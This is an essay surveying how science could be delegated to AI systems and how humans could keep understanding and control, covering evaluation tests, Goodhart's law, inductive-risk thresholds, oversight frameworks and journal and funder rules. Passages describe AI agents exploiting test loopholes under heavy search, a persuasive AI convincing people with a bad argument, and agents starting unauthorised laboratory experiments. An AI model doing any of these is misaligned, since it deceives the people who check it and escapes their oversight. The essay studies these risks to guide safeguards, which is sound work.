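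Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. For deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average, while methods from six researchers closed 20 per cent. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts, and Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as direct. It is better evidence of what easy, repeated testing can achieve than of who has better ideas.

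The follow-up also came closer to real use. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, tried to fix an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. In 60 hours it found a method that closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. But Anthropic did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks, and it acknowledges that no test exists for some failures because they are too rare or too new.

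### "Alien science" and work that only argument can check

In the April report, Anthropic used "alien science" to describe a possible future in which AI systems' ideas become much harder for people to verify, or contain faults people can't easily notice. Anthropic said its researchers could still interpret what the agents had done and why.

Most of the August methods came from the existing literature, so they were not alien in this sense. Of the methods proposed for reducing flattery, 98 per cent used one published technique, which trains a model on its own honest answers. When the researchers accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel, the agents produced less conventional ones. The novelty score of the winning method for reducing flattery rose from 39 to 64, compared with 36 for the human ideas.

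People can evaluate a method they don't understand by testing its results. If an incomprehensible training method made models more honest on hidden tests, at larger scales and in real use, people would have good evidence that it worked under those conditions. Without such tests, the method would be much harder to evaluate. In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes work that people can check by its outcomes from work that they can check only by judging arguments. He is more optimistic about automating the first kind, and thinks it could help people with the second.

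Suppose an artificial scientist claims that a training method will keep future AI systems honest even after they become able to fool every test that people have. No result on today's tests could confirm this, and waiting to find out might be disastrous. People would have to judge the reasoning, and a system that writes persuasively could convince them with a bad argument. The scientist's record on checkable problems would be some evidence of its competence, but that record covers only problems where people can catch errors, and an error in this claim might go unnoticed.

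### Goodhart's law

Scores are subject to Goodhart's law, which is usually taken to mean that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart originally observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people rely on it to control something.

One form of it can occur without cheating. Suppose each method's score is its true quality plus a random error, and both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone who tests 10 methods and keeps the highest scorer can expect it to have a score of about 2.2 but a true quality of only about 1.1. With 150 methods, the expected score is about 3.7 and the expected true quality about 1.9. Testing more methods finds a better one on average, but it also widens the gap between the winner's score and its true quality.

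Loopholes in the test are a worse problem. If one method in a thousand gets a perfect score through some flaw in the test, a person who tries 10 methods has about a 1 per cent chance of finding one. A group of agents that tries 5,000 has a 99 per cent chance, and if it finds one, it will choose that worthless method over all the good ones. So a test that has worked well for human scientists may fail when machines use it, even if the machines aren't trying to cheat.

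Whenever people turn a virtue into a score, a system can raise the score without doing better science. If they reward short theories, it can invent a symbol that hides the complexity. If they measure depth by counting the interventions that an explanation survives, it can supply thousands of trivial ones. Predictive accuracy is harder to inflate because outcomes show whether a prediction was right, but a system that chooses what to forecast can stick to easy cases.

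Using several tests at once, as in the August study, makes loopholes harder to find, and so does keeping some tests hidden. But a hidden test becomes less reliable as a check the more it is used. Chen and colleagues used their hidden test to choose which leading method to examine further, so they no longer treated it as an independent check on that method. They instead used a different kind of evaluation, in which another AI system holds simulated conversations with the model and tries to provoke bad behaviour.

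### Testing for understanding

None of the five shared tests shows whether an artificial scientist understands its own results, or could help people to understand them. In 2022 Krenn and several colleagues proposed a test of this in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*. It adapts the idea that a theory is intelligible to people who can see its consequences without a full calculation:

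1. A teacher, who may be a person or a machine, explains a theory and its typical consequences to a human student.
2. A human referee questions the student and the teacher separately, in a variety of contexts.
3. If the referee can't tell their explanations apart in quality, the teacher counts as having scientific understanding.

The test avoids the question of what happens inside the machine. It is also useful, since a person understands the theory at the end. The referee has to ask about new cases, because a student could otherwise pass by memorising the teacher's phrases. A pass is informative, but a machine that understands a theory could still fail because the theory is too hard for people. A theory with four hundred interacting variables might be too much for any student, just as a good physicist would fail if the student were five years old.

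Kristian Barman, Henk de Regt and two colleagues proposed a benchmark that doesn't need a student, in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (2024). They treat understanding as an ability to do certain things, which people and machines can demonstrate by answering the same questions. The questions have three levels, which the carbon dioxide example can illustrate:

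| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Knowing facts | What is the pressure of one mole in a one-litre container at 300 K? |
| Explaining | Why is it lower than the ideal gas law predicts? |
| Working out what would be different | What would it be if the molecules attracted each other twice as strongly? |

Van der Waals's equation gives about 18.5 atmospheres for the last answer, instead of 22.1. A system that had only memorised measurements couldn't give that answer, because no such gas is on record.

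Goodhart's law applies here too. Developers can train a model on published questions, so examiners would need a steady supply of new ones. They would also need to know the answers. They can calculate the answers to questions about carbon dioxide, but for a theory that only a machine has mastered, they would have to find each answer by experiment or simulation, and for many questions they couldn't. The questions would also be in human terms, so a machine that organised the subject around different concepts might do badly even if it understood the subject well.

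Mathematicians already have something like the teaching test. AGMAI notes that mathematicians who produce important work regularly give seminars at other institutions and answer their colleagues' questions. A mathematician could spend a few months studying a proof that no person yet understands, with the model's help, and then give a seminar on it without the model. If she could answer questions about which assumptions the proof needs and where it would fail without them, her colleagues would have good evidence that at least one person understood it.

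## Who should set the standards, and how could they be enforced?

Tests can help establish how likely a machine's claim is to be true, but not how likely it has to be before people act on it. Suppose an artificial scientist finds a 95 per cent probability that a new food additive is safe. One regulator might approve the additive and another might ask for more studies, even if both read the evidence correctly.

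### When is a claim likely enough?

The answer depends on what mistakes would cost. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, C₁ the cost of accepting it if it is false, and C₂ the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting the claim has an expected cost of (1 − p)C₁, and rejecting it has an expected cost of pC₂. Accepting has the lower expected cost when

p > C₁ / (C₁ + C₂)

If wrongly approving the additive is nine times as bad as wrongly refusing it, the threshold for approval is 0.9, and the regulator should approve. If it is ninety-nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.99, and the regulator should wait, even though the evidence is the same.

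In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued on similar grounds that scientists can't keep values out of their work. Evidence never makes a claim certain, so scientists have to decide whether it is strong enough to accept the claim, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should demand more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

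If scientists report the probability and leave the decision to others, somebody still has to decide whether to accept the figure of 95 per cent, which could be wrong. Mussgnug and colleagues note that the same problem then recurs without end.

Inductive risk is the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that it also affects earlier stages of research. In one of her examples, a study of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, pathologists who examined the same liver slides in different years disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting the doubtful slides as tumours causes more false alarms but misses fewer real dangers. Douglas doesn't let values replace evidence, so a company's wish to sell an additive doesn't count as evidence that it is safe. In the formula, the seriousness of each error changes the threshold but never p.

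An artificial scientist also needs a threshold, even if nobody has written one down. Suppose it gives each of 1,000 additives a 0.95 probability of being safe. If its threshold is 0.9, it will call all of them safe and be wrong about roughly 50. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would make it call none of them safe and hold back about 950 harmless products. A thousand human toxicologists would probably apply a range of thresholds, but copies of one model might all apply the one their training happened to produce. A developer could therefore set the standard for a whole field without meaning to.

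Manski would rather choose policies without accepting any single theory. Suppose the evidence shows only that p lies between 0.85 and 0.95, and that wrongly approving the additive costs 9 while wrongly refusing it costs 1. The expected cost is then between 0.45 and 1.35 for approval and between 0.85 and 0.95 for refusal. A regulator who wants to limit the worst case should refuse, while one who uses the midpoint of p, 0.9, has no reason to prefer either option. Manski's method avoids false certainty, but someone still has to choose the costs and the rule for handling the range. He quotes the economist Paul Samuelson, who thought economists should work out what follows from value judgments whether or not they share them.

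### Kitcher on choosing the questions

Values also affect which questions scientists ask. There are endless truths about any lake, and recording them at random would be useless. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), Kitcher asked which research a society would choose under ideal conditions. Representatives of its different groups would first learn what research could realistically achieve, then hear about one another's needs, revise their preferences and agree on priorities. Kitcher calls science well-ordered if its agenda matches those priorities. He offers this as an alternative both to letting scientists choose and to a simple vote among people who don't know what research could do for them.

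Kitcher didn't think a society had to hold this deliberation, which would be impossibly long. He thought it was enough for the agenda to match what the deliberation would have produced. That standard is more of a problem now than it was in 2001, because an AI system that could predict the result might set a well-ordered agenda without consulting anyone.

### A test for handing work to machines

In October 2026, Heidari and Mohseni published a framework that would keep people in charge of science even if AI became better at it. They assume that AI already does the main work of science better than people, with fewer errors, less bias and less effort, so that their argument will still hold as models improve. They then argue that one indispensable aim of science is what they call durable collective human understanding, in the service of human ends and values.

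They use "understanding" to mean that people can explain a claim and its limits, challenge it, reject it if necessary, and keep the skills to carry on without any particular AI system. It is collective because no individual has to grasp everything, as long as the community's members do between them. It is durable only if each generation teaches the next. An archive of correct results that nobody could explain would not meet this aim.

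Heidari and Mohseni give three reasons to care about understanding. It is valuable in itself, it lets people notice and correct failures, and a society can't govern itself if it can't contest the claims it acts on. Someone who doesn't value understanding for its own sake could still accept the other two reasons. They concede that the need to correct failures would be less pressing if people could verify that AI systems were reliable and shared their aims.

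From this aim they derive a test with two parts:

- Human understanding: researchers should hand a task to AI only if people in their field could still make sense of the results, argue for them and challenge them without its help, and would keep the skills that this takes.
- Human direction: accountable people should judge which questions matter and what findings mean. The public and its institutions set goals, priorities and uses, while researchers answer to their community for how they do the science.

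The public's role and the researchers' overlap. Heidari and Mohseni think the two groups sometimes have to decide together how much evidence is enough when an error would have serious consequences, because that is partly a question of values. Those joint decisions would include setting the costs in the threshold formula.

They apply the test to each phase of research:

| Phase | What AI may do | What people should keep |
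|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Suggest questions and hypotheses | A named researcher chooses and answers for the choice |
| Choosing methods | Propose and criticise methods | Researchers adopt only methods they understand |
| Investigation | Tasks that don't carry the understanding, such as screening papers for a review | The parts that do, such as an ethnographer's relationship with the people studied |
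| Validation | Most checking, and routine repairs | Researchers understand any error that changes a result |
| Interpretation | Offer alternative readings | The final judgment |
| Writing | Polish the text and give feedback | The argument, and the ability to defend every claim |
| Peer review | Check statistics, code and references | A named reviewer judges the central argument |
| Supervision | Help trainees who are already competent | Trainees first learn the core skills without AI |

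The last row protects the skills of future researchers. Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment in which people learned a new programming library with or without AI help. The help impaired their later understanding and debugging and didn't save a significant amount of time.

Nobody can see whether a researcher interpreted the data before asking a chatbot, so the framework relies where it can on things others can check. An examiner can ask a student to defend a method, and a reviewer can ask an author to explain a conclusion. These checks test whether researchers can answer for their work without AI, which matters more than whether they used it.

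Heidari discloses that she adopted the wording of the paper's central definition and two-part test from Claude's suggestions, with minor changes. By the paper's own standard, this is acceptable if the authors can defend both the definition and the test.

### Verified and understood findings

Machines may produce correct results faster than people can absorb them. Heidari and Mohseni therefore separate a verified finding, which has passed checks that the community accepts, from an understood finding, which members of the community can also explain, defend and contest. They propose four rules for managing the gap:

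- A paper that reports an AI-found result says whether any person can explain why it holds.
- An argument that relies on a finding nobody understands says so.
- Funders and institutions treat the work of explaining such findings as research, and pay and credit people for it.
- People start with findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, that support many other findings, or that affect decisions about human ends.

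If a field verified 1,000 findings a year and people could explain 200 of them, it would have 4,000 unexplained findings after five years. Researchers could use the rules to see which findings were risky to build on and which 200 to explain next, though the rules wouldn't reduce the number of unexplained findings.

Read strictly, the first part of the test would stop mathematicians from delegating a proof that no person could follow. The rules also soften this part by letting such a proof enter the record with a label. That seems right, since people lose little by having a correct theorem available, but the framework then depends on honest labels. An author might falsely claim to understand a proof, though this is easier to detect than secret use of AI because others can question the author about the proof.

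### Would insisting on understanding delay cures?

Suppose a disease kills 10,000 people a year, and AI working alone would find a cure two years sooner than research that people led and understood. Insisting on the slower research would lead to 20,000 more deaths.

Heidari and Mohseni reply that their framework governs what counts as understood, not which treatments doctors may use. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it works, and they still use lithium that way. A treatment that passed its trials could reach patients while researchers worked out why it helped. Heidari and Mohseni also argue that relying on things nobody understands is itself risky, because people become less able to foresee and correct the consequences. In an extreme case, people's survival could depend on being able to rebuild or replace the systems they rely on.

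This covers cures that already exist, but in the example the delay occurs during the research. For such cases they propose an urgent-need track, in which people would still choose the goals but AI could take over both investigation and interpretation. The stakes would have to be exceptional, the people affected or their representatives would have to agree through a democratic process, and researchers would have to disclose the decision and prioritize the results for later explanation.

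The track is a sensible concession, but it will be hard to limit. Patients with many diseases could claim that their case is exceptional, and a democratic decision could take months. Heidari and Mohseni admit that their replies don't fully solve the problem, and they don't say how long a delay they would accept for the sake of understanding.

### Is relying on AI like relying on an expert?

Scientists have always depended on colleagues whose work they couldn't follow, but Heidari and Mohseni argue that someone in the community does understand that work, and others can question that person and hold them to account. There is nobody to question if no person understands an AI system's result.

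Koskinen (2023) raises a related problem in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*. On a widely accepted view, collaborating scientists must trust one another as well as rely on one another, and only agents accountable for their actions can be trusted in that way. If a neural network is inherently opaque, no accountable person understands everything it learned in training.

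Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, denies that this is a new problem and offers AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, as a counterexample. Ortmann argues that scientists can rely on an opaque system without that kind of trust if they have established that it is reliable. In a 2020 contest, for example, the organisers compared AlphaFold2's predictions with structures that laboratories had determined but not yet published.

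*Living with Uncertainty* also replies to Koskinen, arguing that developers can be epistemically responsible for what an opaque system does, and that techniques for explaining AI can supply public reasons for the system's outputs. It adds that some uncertainty is inevitable even when people do all the work.

Ortmann's argument is convincing for proteins like those in the tests. A biologist who wants a structure needs a reliable prediction, and a referee's trust in the programmers would add little. But the case for relying on predictions weakens when the proteins are unlike any that laboratories have checked. The argument also doesn't answer Heidari and Mohseni's concern, since they accept that reliability may be enough for knowledge but deny that it is enough for understanding.

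### Could machines join the community or choose its goals?

If AI systems can explain and criticise scientific claims, perhaps their understanding should count as part of the scientific community's. Heidari and Mohseni don't rule out AI membership of that community, but they argue that a machine's understanding would help people explain or contest claims only if the machine could pass it on. They also note that communities decide whom to hold responsible and have changed those decisions before. If AI systems could one day answer for their claims as scientists do, people would have to consider sharing the direction of research with them.

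Someone who values understanding wherever it occurs will not find this decisive, because the framework defines the aim as human understanding from the start. The argument about self-government is harder to dismiss. If a town drank its water on a machine's advice, the machine's understanding of that advice would not enable the residents to contest it.

Another objection, which raises the same difficulty as Kitcher's ideal, is that a perfect AI would know our values and could choose better research questions than today's funders. Heidari and Mohseni welcome AI that proposes agendas, but they hold that values take shape through deliberation. They argue that even if a machine could predict an election with certainty, its prediction would not replace the vote, because the winner's authority comes from the voting. Kitcher asked only that the agenda match the outcome deliberation would reach, so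 they add the requirement that the deliberation take place. This is reasonable for large decisions, such as how much to spend on malaria. It would be absurd for routine choices, such as which of two enzymes to test, and Heidari and Mohseni let people delegate these if they keep control of the standards and the power to refuse.

The last objection is that scientists have always given up some understanding. Most physicists couldn't work out the theory behind their own instruments, and most researchers couldn't do their statistical software's calculations by hand. Heidari and Mohseni reply that this knowledge usually moved to other people, such as toolmakers and specialists. AI can take over a task without anyone retaining the knowledge it displaces, and can also take over the checking that would reveal its errors. Regularly testing what a field's new researchers can do unaided would help show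 whether this is happening there.

### The case for building AI scientists in reformed institutions

Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, are more enthusiastic about automation. They want developers to build AI scientists and institutions to change at the same time. In one design they describe, one agent proposes models, another looks for flaws, a third tests predictions against data, and a fourth coordinates the others. Their prototype, Denario, reportedly identified on its own the hidden symmetries that prevent a type of instability in certain theories of gravity.

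They expect such systems to excel at exploring what existing knowledge makes possible, work they think may account for the overwhelming majority of papers. People would create new conceptual frameworks and decide which possibilities matter. This division of labour is more fragile than Heidari and Mohseni's because part of it rests on something machines supposedly can't do. If an AI system invented a framework as original as Einstein's, that part of the argument for human scientists would fail, but an argument from self-government would not.

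Jimenez and colleagues also list dangers that a theory of scientific understanding could miss. An agent with access to a laboratory could start an unauthorised experiment or help someone make a weapon. Machines could flood the literature with false results, which would become training data for later models. Researchers who can get answers easily may stop developing their own expertise. As a starting point, the team suggests requiring explicit, logged human authorisation for every physical experiment an AI system initiates.

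Hochberg and Thrall's 2026 article *AI will reorganize science* warns, by Heidari and Mohseni's account, that science may reorganise itself around AI evaluators. If an AI reviewer decided which papers a journal accepted, an author could run fifty drafts through a similar model and submit the one with the highest score. Students would learn to write papers that score well, and the reviewer's scoring criteria would become the field's standards without any debate. Jimenez and colleagues fear a similar problem with grants, where a naive AI evaluator could reward proposals for resembling past work.

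Human reviewers also have preferences, and some may judge worse than machines. Gary King and Steven Worthington claim in the title of an October 2026 working paper that AI reviews dominate human peer reviews "at their best". Even if they are right about quality, people would need an independent way to notice when the AI reviewers' standards drifted.

### Tracking and tracing

Ratti offers a way to describe how much control people have over a scientific method or instrument. He adapts it from a debate about autonomous weapons, where philosophers ask what it takes for a person to be meaningfully in control. He proposes two conditions:

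- Tracking: the method responds to the standards that scientists in the field accept, and they can establish that it does.
- Tracing: at least one scientist can follow how the method reached its result, in terms that the field accepts.

His example is the polymerase chain reaction, a routine technique for copying DNA. Biologists can check each step against current benchmarks and explain how the steps produced the final sample, so the technique meets both conditions. A network that sorts scans into cancer and non-cancer by a non-medical mark in the images may score well, but it doesn't respond to medical standards, so tracking fails. Changing a few pixels can also make a network's performance drop, and its calculations are so complex that it's hard to trace why.

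Control comes in degrees, and Ratti doesn't equate it with success. People can have full control of a poor method, but that control makes them more likely to find out that it is poor. In the earlier hospital example, doctors could track the four-hundred-variable theory by comparing its forecasts with what happened to patients, even if none of them could trace a single forecast. That might be enough for predicting who will fall ill, but it would not satisfy Heidari and Mohseni, who also require that the community be able to defend the claim and pass on the skills.

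### Rewarding curiosity and surprise

One way to enforce a standard is to build it into the machine's objective. Krenn and Champion want to turn human research motives into quantities that a computer can calculate. Programmers already have a simple version of this for curiosity. They reward an agent for actions whose consequences it can't yet predict well, which pushes it to explore. Agents with this reward have learned to play many computer games without using the games' scores.

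The reward has a well-known flaw. An agent can never learn to predict random noise, so a television showing static can hold its attention indefinitely. Bayesian surprise avoids this by measuring how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs:

surprise = Σ P(h | D) log₂ [P(h | D) / P(h)]

The sum covers every hypothesis h. P(h) is the agent's probability for h before it sees the data D, and P(h | D) is its probability afterwards. If an agent gives two theories equal chances, and an experiment raises one of them to 90 per cent, the surprise is about 0.53 bits. A screen of static causes no surprise in an agent that already believes the screen is random. Shannon's surprisal, a cruder measure that depends only on how unlikely the data were, would be very high for the same screen, because any particular pattern of static is extremely improbable.

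IBM's Chef Watson project estimated a recipe's novelty using Bayesian surprise, a measure of how much new information changes beliefs, and combined this with an estimate of how pleasant the dish would taste. Human chefs confirmed that many of the recipes were both novel and pleasant. But surprise alone is a poor guide to good science. Suppose two systems end up 99 per cent sure of the same theory. One that started at 50 per cent scores 0.92 bits, and one that started at 1 per cent scores 6.5, so the system with the worse initial judgment gets a score about seven times as high. Data from a faulty instrument can also score highly, because they can change beliefs a great deal.

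These rewards protect fruitfulness by pushing a system towards experiments that could teach it something, but they don't measure whether the lesson matters to anyone. Research leaders gave Krenn's group more than 4,000 ratings of how interesting they found AI-generated ideas, but the group still can't explain what makes an idea interesting. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends that AI scientists balance incremental work with open-ended exploration, but notes that more research is needed on whether they systematically favour certain types of idea.

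### A machine that explains instead of acting

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more drastic change in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their Scientist AI would have no goals to pursue in the world. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would answer questions by averaging over those theories:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

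Suppose the data give one theory of a drug a probability of 0.7 and its rival 0.3. The drug has a 90 per cent chance of working under the first theory and a 20 per cent chance under the second. Scientist AI should estimate the chance at 69 per cent, whereas a system that simply adopted the likelier theory would estimate it at 90.

The design protects honesty about uncertainty, and it removes a motive for deception, because the system would gain nothing from persuading anyone. It doesn't guarantee that people could understand the theories. It also needs an initial probability for each theory, and if these probabilities favour short theories, someone has to choose the language in which length is measured.

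Bengio and colleagues also suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail that would estimate the chance of harm from another system's planned action and block the action if that chance was too high. This brings back the problem of inductive risk. If allowing a harmful experiment would be 9,999 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the guardrail should block any experiment with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm. People would have to decide how bad each error is, even though Scientist AI could estimate the chance of harm.

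### Rules for authors and reviewers

Journals mostly regulate people rather than machines. Since 2023, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has told journals not to list chatbots as authors, because a chatbot can't take responsibility for a paper. Jimenez and colleagues report an emerging consensus among publishers on this rule. One exception is the Agents4Science conference of October 2025, which required an AI system as first author.

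Many journals also ask authors to disclose their use of AI. Jimenez and colleagues point out that nobody can enforce such requests and that their effect on researchers is unclear. They suggest attaching a machine-readable record of what each AI agent did, along with code that lets others rerun the work. The machine-learning conference ICLR required authors and reviewers to disclose their use of AI for its 2026 meeting and held both responsible for what they submitted, with rejection as a possible penalty. The preprint server arXiv announced sanctions in 2026 for submissions with unchecked AI errors, such as invented references.

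These rules protect accountability and, in the case of invented references, accuracy, but they do little for understanding. An author can accept full responsibility for a machine's proof, disclose everything and still be unable to explain why the theorem is true. Heidari and Mohseni's proposed labels would fill this gap and take little effort. Heidari and Mohseni also want papers to separate references the authors read and understood from those they only consulted.

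Human review will be hard to preserve if submissions keep growing. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, proposes that operators of AI agents should earn credits by supplying adequate reviews and spend them on submissions. If each paper needed three reviews, an operator submitting 1,000 papers would have to supply 3,000 reviews. Operators might respond with shallow reviews or trade favours, so Törnberg would have others review the reviews.

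He also proposes that journals judge whether a claim is sound separately from whether it is important. A journal with unlimited space could then publish every sound replication and negative result, and use importance only to decide what to show readers first. This would protect accuracy from the pressure to be exciting, but it would not by itself make the published results more intelligible.

Törnberg runs MoltJournal, an experimental journal for AI agents that applies five of his seven principles, but he reports no results from it yet. His most useful suggestion may be to test rules before adopting them, by giving communities of the same models the same tasks under different rules and counting how many planted errors each community catches. Nobody could run that experiment on human scientists, because the same person can't repeat a career under different rules.

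### Funders and official guidance

Funders can act before research begins. In September 2025 the US National Institutes of Health began limiting each lead researcher to six applications a year. It also said it would not treat applications that AI had substantially developed as the applicants' original ideas. The limit protects reviewers' time and the second rule protects originality, but both apply even when an idea from a machine might be the better one.

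Heidari and Mohseni would instead ask applicants for a plan stating which phases will use AI and how the team will keep its understanding of the work. They also want funders to support a variety of questions and methods. Jimenez and colleagues want this too, but say that few funders currently track methodological diversity. Törnberg suggests that human-governed institutions could set research goals and reward validated progress towards them, while the agents choose their methods. This would protect human direction, but he acknowledges that it could favour whatever progress is easiest to measure.

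The European Commission's guidelines on generative AI in research first appeared in March 2024, and Heidari and Mohseni cite a fourth edition from October 2026. Under the original version, researchers should remain responsible for their output, be open about their use of AI and protect confidential material. They should also avoid substantial use of AI in sensitive work such as peer review. Heidari and Mohseni say such guidance rests mainly on research integrity, meaning accountability, transparency, confidentiality and verification. It therefore protects honesty but doesn't start from an account of what science is for.

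The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research. Companies can also publish results without a journal or a grant, as OpenAI did with its mathematics manuscripts. Heidari and Mohseni accept that norms for the scientific community don't bind such companies in the same way. But a funder could pay mathematicians to explain a company's proofs, and a journal could require anyone who relied on those proofs to say whether any person understood them.
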